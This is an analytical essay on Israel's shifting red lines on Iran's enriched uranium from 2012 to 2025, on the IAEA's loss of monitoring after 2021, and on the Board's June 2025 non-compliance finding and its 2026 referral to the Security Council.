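By February 2013 Iran had produced more than 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, but it held less than 250 kg as gas. Whether it had crossed the line depended on whether one counted the 113 kg it had removed.

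Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence who ran the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, said at the institute's conference in late April that Iran had passed the line "for all practical purposes", according to Kais's *Yadlin*, a report on the Israeli news site Ynet. He later softened this, saying that if Iran kept enriching at the same rate, it would cross the line "in a clear manner" towards the end of the year, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Yadlin*.

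A week earlier Netanyahu had told the BBC that one bomb took 250 kg of 20 percent uranium and that Iran had gone "from 110 to roughly 170", which left it 80 kg short. Neither the August nor the November total was 110 kg, but the stock would have passed that figure at about the time of his UN speech. On 29 April he answered Yadlin without naming him. According to The Forward's *Benjamin Netanyahu Insists Iran Hasn't Crossed Israel's Nuclear Red Line*, he told his parliamentary faction that Iran had not yet crossed the line but was "approaching it systematically".

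The Jerusalem Post's *Iran crossing red line with yellowcake* (2013) reports the calculation Yadlin gave at a conference in New York. Of the 110 kg of gas Iran had put into conversion, only 30 kg had become reactor fuel, and the other 80 kg was oxide powder. Yadlin added the powder to the 170 kg still in gas form, for a total of 250 kg. The defence minister, Moshe Ya'alon, had said of the converted uranium that "you cannot make an egg out of an omelette". Yadlin's answer, in effect, was that this was true only of the 30 kg made into fuel.

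The chemistry supported Yadlin's view. Iran already turned uranium ore concentrate into gas at an industrial plant, and Arms Control Wonk (2013) explained that the oxide made from 20 percent gas could be converted back in more or less the same way, because the starting compound is the same. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA deputy director-general for safeguards, thought that converting it back would take about a week. The Washington Institute reported his conclusion that Iran had found a way around the line instead of respecting it.

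His claim about the fuel also fits what the IAEA had published. By August 2012 Iran had made oxide containing 31.1 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, but the fuel items it had produced from such uranium contained less than 5 kg.

The total of exactly 250 kg is harder to defend. Iran would have had to turn back into gas every kilogram that had gone into conversion and not become fuel. The agency's August 2012 figures suggest sizeable losses or delays. Iran had fed in 71.25 kg of gas, containing about 48 kg of uranium, and only about two thirds of that uranium had come out as oxide. Some of the rest may have still been in the equipment, and Iran might have recovered it later. Yadlin needed a figure for that remaining third to add the gas and powder together, but his sum did not include one.

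Netanyahu never published a counting rule, but his timetable implies that he counted only the 20 percent uranium still in gas form. He told the UN that Iran would reach his red line by spring 2013, or by summer at the latest. By August 2012 Iran had made 189.4 kg of 20 percent uranium in all, and it was adding 14.8 kg a month. At that rate, the total would have reached 225 kg by the end of October and 250 kg before the new year. The Jerusalem Center for Public Affairs' *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) made the same calculation and found that, counted this way, Iran should have reached the line in autumn 2012. Only 91.4 kg was still in gas form, and starting from that amount, the same rate gives mid-May 2013 for 225 kg and early July for 250 kg, which fits Netanyahu's dates.

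Netanyahu's later statements agree with this. In July 2013 he told CBS News that Iran had "about 190 kilos out of the 250" (*Face the Nation transcripts July 14, 2013*, 2013). In May the IAEA had reported that Iran held 182 kg as gas, out of 324 kg produced.

| What one counts | February 2013 | When it reaches 250 kg |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 percent gas ever produced | 280 kg | Between November 2012 and February 2013 |
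| Gas, plus oxide not yet made into fuel (Yadlin) | about 250 kg | Spring 2013 |
| Gas only (Netanyahu) | 167 kg | Never |

Netanyahu was therefore right about his own line, but Yadlin had identified a weakness in it. The line was meant to keep Iran at least some months from a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium, and turning powder back into gas would add only about a week to that time. Converting the gas to powder did give a chance of warning, because the agency had the conversion and fuel plants at Isfahan under safeguards, and a government that began turning reactor material back into centrifuge feed would have had trouble explaining it to the inspectors.

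Even a "gas only" count was ambiguous. The August 2012 report listed 96.3 kg as fed into conversion, but its text gave 71.25 kg as the amount that had actually entered the process by 12 August. The other 25 kg was probably still gas in cylinders. By May 2013 the IAEA was explaining in a footnote that its figure for remaining gas included cylinders attached to the conversion line. Counted that way, the stock at the time of the UN speech would have been about 25 kg higher. Nobody seems to have fought over the difference, because it would not have put the stock over the line, but it would have mattered a good deal to a country with 240 kg.

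Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent never reached 250 kg while the 2012 red line applied. It was nearly 200 kg when Iran and six powers signed an interim deal in November 2013. Iran then stopped enriching above 5 percent, and by February the IAEA (2014) counted 160.6 kg, which Iran was diluting or converting.

### From a quantity to a level

After Iran began enriching to 60 percent in April 2021, Israeli officials stopped using the old limit on 20 percent uranium, which no longer described the danger. By February 2025 Iran held 606.8 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent, or about 900 kg as gas, more than three times the amount Netanyahu had once said Iran must not have.

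In March 2023 Israeli officials described a new threshold based on enrichment level. Axios' *Scoop* cites a senior official who said Israel had told the Biden administration and several European governments that Iran could trigger a strike by enriching above 60 percent. Unlike in 2012, the government was deliberately not announcing a public red line. A second official said the Iranians had received the message and "totally internalized our position".

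Israel drew the line at 60 percent enrichment, the level Iran had already reached, so any higher enrichment would cross it. According to Axios, Israel did not want to name 90 percent, or weapons grade, because officials believed Iran would then feel free to enrich to just below that level and build up a stock there. The worry was sensible, because uranium enriched to 85 percent is for practical purposes bomb material, and a bomb-builder could use it without enriching it further.

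Inspectors had found particles of uranium enriched to 84 percent at Fordow in January, but the senior official told Axios that Israel did not regard them as meaningful, since Iran had not amassed any material at that level. The threshold therefore applied to uranium that Iran collected, which inspectors weigh, and not to stray particles on a swab.

Such a rule made sense because a threat tied to single particles could have been triggered by accident. Centrifuge cascades briefly produce uranium above the intended level when operators start or adjust them, and inspectors had been finding the traces for years. In 2012 the agency reported particles above the 5 percent limit at Natanz and attributed them to a "known technical phenomenon". At Fordow that year it found some above 20 percent, then checked the product cylinder and measured 19.2 percent. The drawback of ignoring such particles is that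 Iran could test a higher level for a short time and call it a fluctuation.

Three months later, a senior official gave a different number, one that officials in March had been anxious not to name. In Israel Hayom's *'Iran knows breakout to 90% enrichment will result in an Israeli strike'*, published on 11 June 2023, the official said Iran knew that "breaking out to 90% purity" would result in an Israeli strike. The official also said Netanyahu had made this threshold clear on his recent visits to European capitals.

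The two statements may be compatible. In March one official said that enrichment above 60 percent "could" trigger a strike, and in June another said that 90 percent "will result" in one. Israel may have considered a strike possible above 60 percent and certain at 90, or the two officials may have described the same policy differently. Outsiders could not tell which, because there was no text to check.

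Neither version limited how much 60 percent uranium Iran could hold, and this turned out to matter more than the difference between the two. The next table compares the agency's figures with the Israeli threshold at the time. For 2024 and 2025 it uses the thresholds that officials had given the press in 2023, and it counts 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent as one bomb's worth.

| IAEA report | Most highly enriched stock | Israeli threshold | Position |
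|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 91.4 kg of gas at 20 percent | 240 to 250 kg of gas at 20 percent (drawn that September) | 37 percent of the limit |
| May 2013 | 182 kg of gas at 20 percent | The same | 73 percent of the limit |
| February 2014 | 160.6 kg of gas at 20 percent | The same | 64 percent of the limit |
| February 2023 | 87.5 kg of uranium at 60 percent | Enrichment above 60 percent (March 2023) | Not crossed; 2 bombs' worth |
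| February 2024 | 121.5 kg of uranium at 60 percent | Above 60 percent, or 90 percent (June 2023) | Not crossed; 2 bombs' worth |
| November 2024 | 182.3 kg of uranium at 60 percent | The same | Not crossed; 4 bombs' worth |
| February 2025 | 274.8 kg of uranium at 60 percent | The same | Not crossed; 6 bombs' worth |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg of uranium at 60 percent | The same | Not crossed; 9 bombs' worth |

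The rows for 2012 to 2014 give the mass of uranium hexafluoride gas, while the later rows give the mass of the uranium alone. The 182 kg for November 2024 therefore contained about 50% more uranium than the 182 kg for May 2013, and it was enriched to three times the level.

### Was everything below the line safe?

Herzog raised the main objection within three weeks of the 2012 speech. He wrote that an opponent can infer from a published line that it is "permitted" to go right up to it, and that the opponent keeps the initiative because it decides when to go further. He added that Iran could take the line seriously and still go on enriching to 3.5 percent, build and fortify more sites, install a new generation of centrifuges, pursue plutonium and prepare the equipment for making weapons. Israel itself had been telling Washington that Iran should not be free to develop such capabilities while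 immune from attack.

BICOM saw the same implication and treated it partly as a merit, because Iran would know from a clear line how to avoid being bombed. It could stop making 20 percent enriched uranium, ship its stock abroad or convert it into fuel. According to Israel National News, Yadlin called the line "a problematic definition in itself" because Iran could build a wide nuclear infrastructure without crossing it.

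The IAEA's reports for the following months support Herzog on several points. In August 2012 the main hall at Natanz had 55 complete cascades. By May 2013 it had 79 of the same older type, plus four of a faster model, the IR-2m, which was new to the site. Fordow went from 2,140 centrifuges to 2,710. At Arak, where Iran was building a reactor that could yield plutonium, the reactor vessel had arrived. None of this counted toward Netanyahu's red line. Inspectors counted the machines as carefully as the gas, so he could have set a limit on centrifuges too, and anyone could have checked it.

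Netanyahu later made much the same complaint. In July 2013 he said that faster centrifuges would let Iran "jump the line" within a few weeks. At the UN that October he acknowledged that Iran had been "very careful not to cross that line" but said that it was getting ready to race across it at a time of its choosing (Netanyahu (2013), in *PM Netanyahu addresses UN General Assembly*). He now wanted Iran to end all enrichment, give up its enriched uranium, dismantle Fordow and its advanced centrifuges, and stop work at Arak.

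The interim deal signed the next month would reduce Iran's stock of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent to zero, but Netanyahu called it a "historic mistake". Graham Allison of Harvard thought that Netanyahu should have welcomed it by Netanyahu's own measure (Allison (2013), in *Did Obama best Bibi's red line?*). Allison was right about the stockpile, but the deal left Iran with centrifuges that could make more, and this had been the objection to the measure from the start. Netanyahu had given the public one simple measure of the danger, so he found it hard to explain why a deal that reduced it to zero was bad.

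Netanyahu answered the objection by arguing that a line is useful because the other side stops there. Two weeks before the UN speech, he told CNN that if the Iranians knew of a point they could not pass without consequences, "I think they will actually not cross it" (*Prime Minister Netanyahu's Interview with Candy Crowley*, 2012). He cited President Kennedy's line in the Cuban missile crisis. At the UN, he also cited an American warning earlier in 2012, after which Iran had dropped a threat to close the Strait of Hormuz. On this view, the line was meant to win time for sanctions and diplomacy, and a country building centrifuges below it is at least not making bomb fuel.

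There is some evidence that the red line worked in this limited sense. Iran removed increasing amounts of gas enriched to 20 percent from its stock as the total approached 250 kg. At Fordow it kept feeding the same four cascades (696 centrifuges) while twelve others were ready or nearly ready. If Iran had wanted 250 kg of the gas quickly, it would have switched them on.

Iran's conversion of its 20 percent enriched uranium is weaker evidence that the red line worked than Netanyahu's admirers supposed. The Jerusalem Post recalled that people around the world had credited him with pressing Iran into converting 40 percent of that stock. But most of the conversion came before his speech. Iran had begun it in December 2011, and the August 2012 report already showed 96.3 kg of the roughly 111 kg it had committed by February 2013. Iran also had other reasons to be careful that winter. Sanctions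 were hurting it, talks with the six powers resumed in February, and a presidential election was due in June. Because the removals started before the speech, the red line can at most explain why they sped up in the spring of 2013.

A state that accepts the objection but still wants a line could draw several, as a Washington Institute analysis proposed in order to close every route to a bomb. Altman and Miller start from the premise that a state seeking a bomb can exploit weaknesses in each kind of line, whether it is drawn at enrichment, assembly or a nuclear test. Several lines need not share the same weak points, but only some of them can rest on inspectors' figures. The agency could count centrifuges and weigh gas, but a line at weapon design would have depended on secret intelligence, which Netanyahu had wanted to avoid. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, sees a deeper fault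 in the preference for tangible indicators, which he thinks drew attention away from the goals that give them meaning.

Herzog hoped that Israel and the United States would quietly agree on lines covering several parts of the programme. He argued that publicity had forced President Obama to refuse Israel's demand openly and had made it humiliating for Iran to comply. Israel came closer to this approach in 2023, when it passed its warnings through other governments, though journalists soon had them. A private line is easier to move and easier to obey without losing face. But outsiders cannot check it, and when versions differ, as they did between March and June 2023, they cannot tell which one applies.

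Israel's red lines moved over time. Herzog had understood the 2012 line to forbid both accumulating enough 20 percent material for a bomb and any enrichment above 20 percent. Iran began enriching to 60 percent in 2021, and by 2023 Israel's threshold was enrichment above 60 percent. The American Interest's *Why "Red Lines" Are a Bad Idea for Dealing with Iran* warned that constant shifting of this kind seriously damages the credibility of those who draw the lines.

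Iran's stock of 60 percent uranium grew by 34 kg in the year after the March 2023 warning, and by 134 kg in the quarter before May 2025. Israel's 2012 limit of one bomb's worth would have been 42 kg at that enrichment, and Iran already had twice that before the 2023 warning. When Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, the IAEA had still not reported any stock enriched above 60 percent. Netanyahu justified the war by the number of bombs Iran could make from the stock that the warning had allowed.

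## What did the IAEA lose sight of in 2021 and 2022?

Between February 2021 and June 2022, the IAEA lost its record of how many centrifuges Iran was building and how much uranium ore concentrate and heavy water it was producing. Inspectors could still weigh Iran's declared uranium, which all of Israel's thresholds applied to, so the published stockpile figures stayed accurate. But it became harder to rule out that Iran was enriching uranium at an undeclared site.

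### How inspectors cover the time between visits

Inspectors cannot be in every building all the time, so they rely on equipment that records what happens while they are away. They call the unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes two ways of keeping it. Containment means walls, containers and other barriers, usually closed with seals, that stop anyone from reaching or moving an item unnoticed. Surveillance means watching in person or with cameras and other recording devices. Some seals are single-use loops with a unique number and markings, while others contain a battery-powered circuit that logs every opening. Unattended monitors also take measurements, such as the flow of a liquid through a pipe.

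Once inspectors have weighed and sealed a cylinder of uranium, they do not need to weigh the uranium again on their next visit if the seal, its wire and the cylinder are intact. If the seal is broken, they can still find out whether any uranium is missing by measuring it and comparing the result with Iran's accounts.

The safeguards agreement does not cover centrifuge parts such as rotor tubes, the cylinders that spin inside the machines, and bellows, the flexible joints between them. After a gap in the monitoring record, inspectors can count the parts that remain, but they cannot tell how many were removed before they arrived. Only footage or the workshop's own records, which Iran keeps, could settle that.

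Until February 2021 Iran declared how many rotor tubes and bellows it had made, and the IAEA checked the declarations by continuously monitoring the workshops. The record was already incomplete, because Iran was making some tubes from carbon fibre that the agency was not monitoring. The IAEA could still publish a full balance for heavy water that month. Since the previous report, Iran had produced 7.0 tonnes, shipped 5.4 tonnes abroad, used 2.2 tonnes in research and recovered 4.0 tonnes by purifying contaminated water, which raised its stock by 3.4 tonnes to 131.4 tonnes. Iran then stopped supplying figures. It had said its heavy water plant could produce 20 tonnes a year, so by May 2025 the plant could have made up to 85 tonnes that no inspector had measured.

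### Recordings under seal

On 23 February 2021 Iran's government ended inspections that went beyond the safeguards agreement, as a new Iranian law required. Two days earlier, Grossi and Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had agreed on a stopgap in Tehran. The agency's equipment would keep recording for up to three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal, and the agency would see them only if Iran returned to the 2015 deal.

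This arrangement could not provide timely warning. If Iran had sent rotor tubes to a secret plant in March 2021, a camera might have filmed them leaving, but the IAEA would not have known at the time. The agency could only reconstruct events later, provided that the recordings survived and both sides still wanted the deal.

On 24 May Grossi and Salehi extended the storage of recordings by a month. According to the IAEA's September report, Iran wrote on 28 May that it had not extended the understanding and had only decided not to erase the data for up to a month. Iran then did not answer Grossi's letters about the next step, and the agency heard only informally that its cameras were still running.

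The cameras did not send their data to Vienna, and the agency's rules require such equipment to be serviced at least every three months. Servicing was due by about 24 August. Inspectors serviced the equipment from 20 to 22 September, nearly four weeks late, after Grossi reached a new agreement with Salehi's successor, Mohammad Eslami. The IAEA reported that Iran let them into every place they needed to reach except a workshop at Karaj that made rotor tubes and bellows.

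### The missing recorder at Karaj

The Karaj workshop was damaged on 23 June 2021, and Iran blamed Israeli sabotage. Iran took down the agency's four cameras and did not show them to inspectors until 4 September. One was in pieces, another was badly damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without viewing the data. The fourth camera's recording unit and storage medium were missing. Iran's atomic energy organisation said sabotage had destroyed the records, but Grossi found the disappearance "very strange" (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*).

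Iran turned inspectors away from the Karaj workshop three times in autumn 2021 (Davenport 2021, *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*). It said it was investigating whether the attackers had used the agency's cameras, an idea Grossi "categorically" rejected. In November, officials told the Wall Street Journal that Iran had made parts for about 170 centrifuges there since August, with no agency camera in the building. The newspaper also reported that there was no evidence Iran was diverting centrifuges to secret work.

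Two weeks later the agency confirmed that Iran had begun enriching uranium at Fordow with a cascade of 166 IR-6 centrifuges, one of its most advanced models. When a reporter asked Grossi whether the centrifuges came from Karaj, he answered that "it would be a logical conclusion", Masterson writes. The earlier newspaper figure, which came from unnamed officials, is close to 166, but the agency had no production count of its own to compare with the machines at Fordow.

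Under an agreement of 15 December, the agency gave Iran a sample camera for Iranian security and judicial officials to examine in the inspectors' presence (IAEA, 2021). The agency then installed new cameras at the Karaj workshop. It could not rule out that the workshop had produced parts before then, and in June 2022 it conceded that it could no longer recover the full record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. If Israel attacked Karaj, as Iran claimed, then Israel caused this gap and some of the doubt about whether Iran had centrifuges outside the declared plants.

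### The removal of 27 cameras

On 8 June 2022 the Board censured Iran, by 30 votes to two with three abstentions, over uranium traces at undeclared sites. Iran responded by telling the agency to remove all equipment that went beyond the safeguards agreement. Over the next three days inspectors took down 27 cameras, a device that continuously measured enrichment at the main Natanz plant and a flow meter at the heavy-water plant, and stored them on site under seal. About 40 cameras covered by the safeguards agreement stayed in place, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*.

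At a press conference on 9 June, Grossi gave Iran three to four weeks to reverse the decision. He explained the deadline in remarks transcribed in The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*. The agency knew the capacity of Iran's workshops, so it could estimate what they would make during a short gap in monitoring, but over a longer gap the estimate would become worthless. If governments then revived the 2015 deal, the number of centrifuges Iran had to begin with would be "anybody's guess". Grossi called this a "fatal blow" to the deal.

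Grossi's deadline did not apply to the stockpile figure. Earlier that week he had said that Iran was close to having enough material for a bomb. When a journalist asked whether the removal changed his view, he replied that nothing had happened to affect "that quantitative assessment", although the agency would see less of what Iran was doing.

When Iran removed 27 surveillance cameras from its nuclear sites, the IAEA lost the footage they would have gone on recording, and with it the chance to fully reconstruct what had happened there. It lost no current information, because it had not seen footage from these cameras for more than fifteen months. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran is removing 27 surveillance cameras at nuclear sites, U.N. says* reported that the step would further impair the agency's ability to track enrichment, which was only partly true. The one device that measured enrichment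 was at the main Natanz plant, where Iran enriched to no more than 5 percent, while the 60 percent uranium came from the pilot plant next to it.

The deadline passed in early July. The IAEA wrote that by September, repairing the record would have taken wider inspections, all of Iran's own records for the missing period, and a check that the sealed footage was complete and accurate. Even if all this succeeded, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming how many centrifuges and how much heavy water Iran had. After a joint statement in March 2023, Iran let the agency put cameras back in the rotor and bellows workshops at Isfahan, but the agency had no access to the recordings, and by then the gap had lasted at least eight months (IAEA, 2023). In May 2025 the IAEA wrote that it could never restore its knowledge of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water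 and ore concentrate.

### What inspectors could still check

The May 2025 report gives the date inspectors last verified each part of the programme. Most dates are either within three weeks of the report or more than four years old.

| Part of the programme | Last verified | What the agency knew in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium stocks | 17 May 2025 | Weight and enrichment level at declared sites |
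| Enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow | 27 and 28 May 2025 | Number and type of machines installed and running |
| Making of centrifuges and their parts | February 2021 | No count of production or of machines held elsewhere |
| Uranium ore concentrate | February 2021 | No count of production or stocks |
| Heavy-water plant | February 2021 | From satellite images, that it was operating |
| Work that could help in designing a bomb | February 2021 | No checks under the deal's rules |

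Inspectors kept checking Iran's uranium throughout the 2022 dispute. On 22 August, ten weeks after the cameras came down, they verified 36.5 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent, stored at the Isfahan fuel plant. Grossi had warned Iran in February 2021 that without the additional measures the agency might be unable to keep issuing factual reports, but it continued to issue them on uranium, at least, for another four years.

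The loss of daily access to the enrichment plants grew more serious as breakout time shrank. In June 2022 Davenport, writing for the Arms Control Association, put breakout time at under ten days and warned that Iran might try to make weapons-grade uranium between inspections.

### The trucks at Fordow

In 2024 inspectors at Fordow watched trucks bring IR-6 centrifuges into the mountain. The delivery was expected, because Iran had told the agency that it would install hundreds more of them. But the inspectors did not know where the machines had come from, an official familiar with their work told Reuters. Without the monitoring that ended in 2021, they could count the centrifuges that arrived but could not trace them back to the workshop or check that every rotor made was either in a plant or in a known store.

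The delivery showed that Iran could make and keep hundreds of advanced centrifuges without the agency knowing where. Reuters reported that the agency saw the roughly 20,000 centrifuges installed at Iran's enrichment plants but did not know how many more Iran had made and kept elsewhere. The delivery was not evidence of a secret enrichment plant, because Iran had announced the machines and put them where inspectors could see them.

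The agency's figures show roughly how much room for error this left. In February 2021 Iran had four complete cascades of advanced centrifuges at the main Natanz plant and none at Fordow. By May 2025 the two plants had 75 between them. At about 174 machines per cascade, that is an increase of more than 12,000 advanced centrifuges in four years. Some probably came out of storage, but inspectors had no record of how many Iran had built in that time.

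If Iran had kept back one centrifuge in seventy, it would have had enough for a full extra cascade. By Goldston's figures, that cascade could have turned 60 percent enriched uranium into enough material for one bomb in 25 days.

### Where a hidden plant would get its uranium

A hidden plant needs uranium as well as machines, and its effect on the stockpile figure depends on where the uranium comes from.

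Iran could have taken the uranium from the declared stock. The plant would then have been small and fast, but inspectors would have found cylinders missing on their next visit. The drop in the stockpile figure would have been a warning, though perhaps a late one, and nobody would have known where the uranium had gone. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) worried about this route because Iran kept most of its 20 and 60 percent uranium at the Isfahan fuel plant, which inspectors might not have monitored as thoroughly as Natanz and Fordow. It wanted more frequent inspections there. Iran began to accept stricter safeguards at the Isfahan plant in February 2025.

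In 2022, Davenport drew a more hopeful conclusion from Iran's decision to store the material at Isfahan. She thought it suggested Iran had no immediate plan to make weapons-grade uranium, since it would first have to bring the gas back to an enrichment plant, which would take time and make detection more likely. Her argument is sound if Iran could enrich only at Natanz and Fordow. If Iran had a secret cascade, it could have taken the gas straight from Isfahan to that site. Whether it had one depended on how many centrifuges it had built, and the agency could no longer count them.

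The other possible source was ore concentrate that Iran had never declared. If Iran had used it to make bomb material elsewhere, no cylinder would have gone missing and every figure in the quarterly reports would have stayed correct. This route also requires a secret plant to turn the concentrate into gas, and it is much slower. The small plant in Iran Watch's example would need more than four years to make fuel for five weapons. But by May 2025, the agency had gone more than four years without checking Iran's ore concentrate or visiting undeclared sites, so a plant that started in early 2021 would have had nearly enough time to make that much.

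### How much weaker did the yardstick become?

The Institute for Science and International Security (2022) thought the months without monitoring at Karaj cast doubt on whether the agency could ever establish if Iran had diverted centrifuge parts. Even if Iran handed over the stored footage, inspectors would have to review a year and a half of video. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Reuters in 2025 that there was a significant risk the agency would lack a complete picture even after a new deal, and he asked whether Washington could accept that. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group was somewhat more hopeful. He thought piecing together a baseline might take months, but that governments needed one before they could trust an agreement.

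Iran could still point to continuing inspections. In May 2025 it had 124 IAEA inspectors accredited to work in the country, and they were still verifying all of its declared uranium enriched to 60 percent. The suspicion about Karaj concerned what Iran could have done, and the officials who described the unmonitored production in 2021 had no evidence of diversion.

Both sides were right about different uses of the figure. A government that wanted to know whether Iran had crossed a line at Natanz or Fordow could rely on the reports almost as much as before. If inspectors found a stock enriched to 90 percent, uncertainty about rotor tubes would not cast doubt on that finding. But a government that wanted assurance that Iran had not crossed the line anywhere had much less evidence. A hidden plant had been unlikely because the agency could count centrifuges, follow the ore concentrate and visit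 places that Iran had not declared, and it lost all three abilities.

The agency could therefore still have proved a breach, but it could offer much less assurance that there had been none. If Iran was keeping to the limit, this hurt Iran too, because it had given up its best way to show that it had no secret plant. Other governments had to rely on their intelligence services to find one, and the public could not check what those services reported.

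## What did the Board find in June 2025, and how was the finding used?

On 31 May 2025 Grossi sent the Board of Governors two reports on Iran. One gave the latest stockpile figures, including 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. The other dealt with uranium that Iran had worked on in secret, mostly before 2004, and had never accounted for. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June, it based the finding on the second report. Israel attacked early the next morning, and its government cited both the stockpile and the finding.

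### Four places Iran had not declared

The Board had asked for the second report the previous November. The request, which Grossi quoted in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025, GOV/2025/25), was for a "comprehensive and updated assessment" of any undeclared material by spring 2025.

Inspectors had been asking about four sites since 2019. On 9 June, Grossi told the Board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three of them during visits in 2019 and 2020 (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The fourth, Lavisan-Shian, had been a headquarters of Iran's early weapons programme until Iran razed it. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025) review the agency's conclusions site by site in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*.

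| Place | What the agency concluded that Iran did there | What became of the site |
|---|---|---|
| Lavisan-Shian | In 2003, drilled and processed natural uranium for neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb | Iran razed it in late 2003 and early 2004 |
| Marivan | In 2003, ran explosive tests, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems | Iran demolished buildings there after the agency asked to visit in 2019 |
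| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium until 2003 | Iran cleared it in 2003 and 2004 |
| Turquzabad | From 2009 to 2018, stored equipment and possibly material from the earlier work | Iran emptied it in 2018 and 2019 |

The agency concluded that the uranium used at Lavisan-Shian came from about 10 kg of metal, which Iran had produced in undeclared experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. Iran had said that the laboratory's material later went to the conversion plant at Isfahan, but the agency found that some of the uranium was missing. Inspectors could not tell whether Iran had used it up, mixed it with declared material or still had it somewhere outside safeguards. They also could not trace what had been at Turquzabad.

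The missing metal was too little to make a bomb. If all 10 kg was natural uranium, it contained about 71 grams of uranium-235, whereas Iran's May 2025 stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent contained about 245 kg. The metal mattered because inspectors can vouch for a country's programme only if the country has declared everything, and they had good evidence that Iran had not.

The agency dated this organised programme to the years up to the early 2000s. It also wrote that it had "no credible indications" of an undeclared, structured programme still under way. Kelsey Davenport, in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern*, treated that sentence as critical and thought the rest added detail to what was already known. Albright and colleagues objected to the word "structured" because, in their view, Iran's weapons work continued after 2003 in a smaller, better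 hidden form that a search for a structured programme would miss. They have a point that the sentence rules out little, especially as inspectors had been unable to visit undeclared places since 2021. But it was the agency's most recent published judgment on whether Iran was secretly working on a bomb, and it was two weeks old when Israel attacked.

### Iran's answer

Iran's Permanent Mission to the IAEA replied three days after the report. Its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) made several arguments of uneven quality.

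Iran's main argument was that the Board had closed the file in December 2015, when it accepted a "final assessment" of Iran's past nuclear work as part of the JCPOA. Davenport answered that this decision closed the inquiry into weapons work, while the new questions concerned accounting for nuclear material, a duty that does not expire. Inspectors took their samples in 2019 and 2020, so the Board could not have considered them in 2015.

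Iran also complained that the agency relied on forged documents and photographs supplied by Israel. The complaint has some merit for Marivan, where photographs of neutron detectors were part of the case, but less for the uranium particles, which inspectors collected themselves. Iran attributed the particles to sabotage and offered to supply supporting documents "in due course". Saboteurs could conceivably have scattered uranium dust in a yard, but that would not explain a shortfall in a laboratory's records. Iran replied that the laboratory's material had been under agency seal since 2003, but the seal does not show what had left the laboratory before then.

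Iran said the agency had never raised the neutron sources or the missing metal with it before publishing the allegations. If true, that is a fair objection to the procedure. Iran also said its uranium enriched to 60 percent, which the NPT does not prohibit, was irrelevant to a report about undeclared sites.

### What the Board decided

The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution. It passed by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against it, and two members did not vote, according to Jones (2025), in *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*. Just over half of the Board's 35 governments voted in favour.

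The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), GOV/2025/38, contains two legal findings by the Board about Iran's conduct and the agency's knowledge. It has the same title as Grossi's report.

- Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The Board made this finding under Article XII.C of the Statute, which obliges it to report a breach to the Security Council.
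- The agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This finding came under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement.

The Board found under Article 19 that inspectors could not give an assurance that Iran had diverted no nuclear material, because they did not know where the old uranium had gone. It did not find that Iran had diverted any. Article 19 applies whenever inspectors cannot give that assurance, whatever the reason.

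The Board added that Grossi's inability to call the programme exclusively peaceful raised questions "within the competence" of the Security Council. It put off reporting to the Council, saying only that it would address "the timing and content" of the report. Iran International reported that diplomats had told Reuters a report to the Council would take a second resolution. The Board told Iran to explain the particles at two of the sites, say where the missing material or equipment was, hand over documents and let inspectors in. It also expressed support for the talks between Iran and the United States, whose sixth round was due in Muscat that Sunday.

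Outsiders had given the sponsors conflicting advice. Albright and colleagues wanted the Board to refer Iran to the Council at once and the Europeans to bring back the UN sanctions. Davenport thought Iran should answer for its violations, but she warned that a resolution during negotiations would provoke Iran and could raise the risk of conflict. The sponsors chose a middle course, a formal finding with the consequences postponed. Iran reacted much as Davenport had predicted. Within hours it announced a new enrichment site and said it would put advanced centrifuges into Fordow.

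In a joint statement that day, Iran called the resolution political and observed that no agency report had "referred to non-compliance or diversion". Grossi had not used the word non-compliance about Iran when he spoke to the Board on 9 June, although he did say that Iran's refusal to apply modified Code 3.1 was contrary to its legal obligations. Iran's observation was accurate, but it was no argument against the finding, because the Board is responsible for judging non-compliance.

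Russia and China set out their objection most fully in September 2026, when the Board finally reported Iran to the Security Council. In a joint statement with Iran, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), they said that the referral "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter. The American ambassador, Wells Griffith, speaking for the four sponsors, said the referral was needed to show "that safeguards obligations are not optional". The sponsors had the stronger legal argument, because Article XII.C requires the Board to make the report. Russia and China's objection about politicisation was stronger than their legal one, because the governments on the Board had chosen when to report.

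### The stockpile was not the offence

The resolution refers to the 60 percent enriched uranium only once, in the preamble, which notes Grossi's "serious concern" about Iran's rapid accumulation of highly enriched uranium. The preamble gives no quantity and does not mention the 60 percent figure. None of the thirteen numbered paragraphs that follow refers to enrichment, and none of the steps required of Iran would have reduced the stock.

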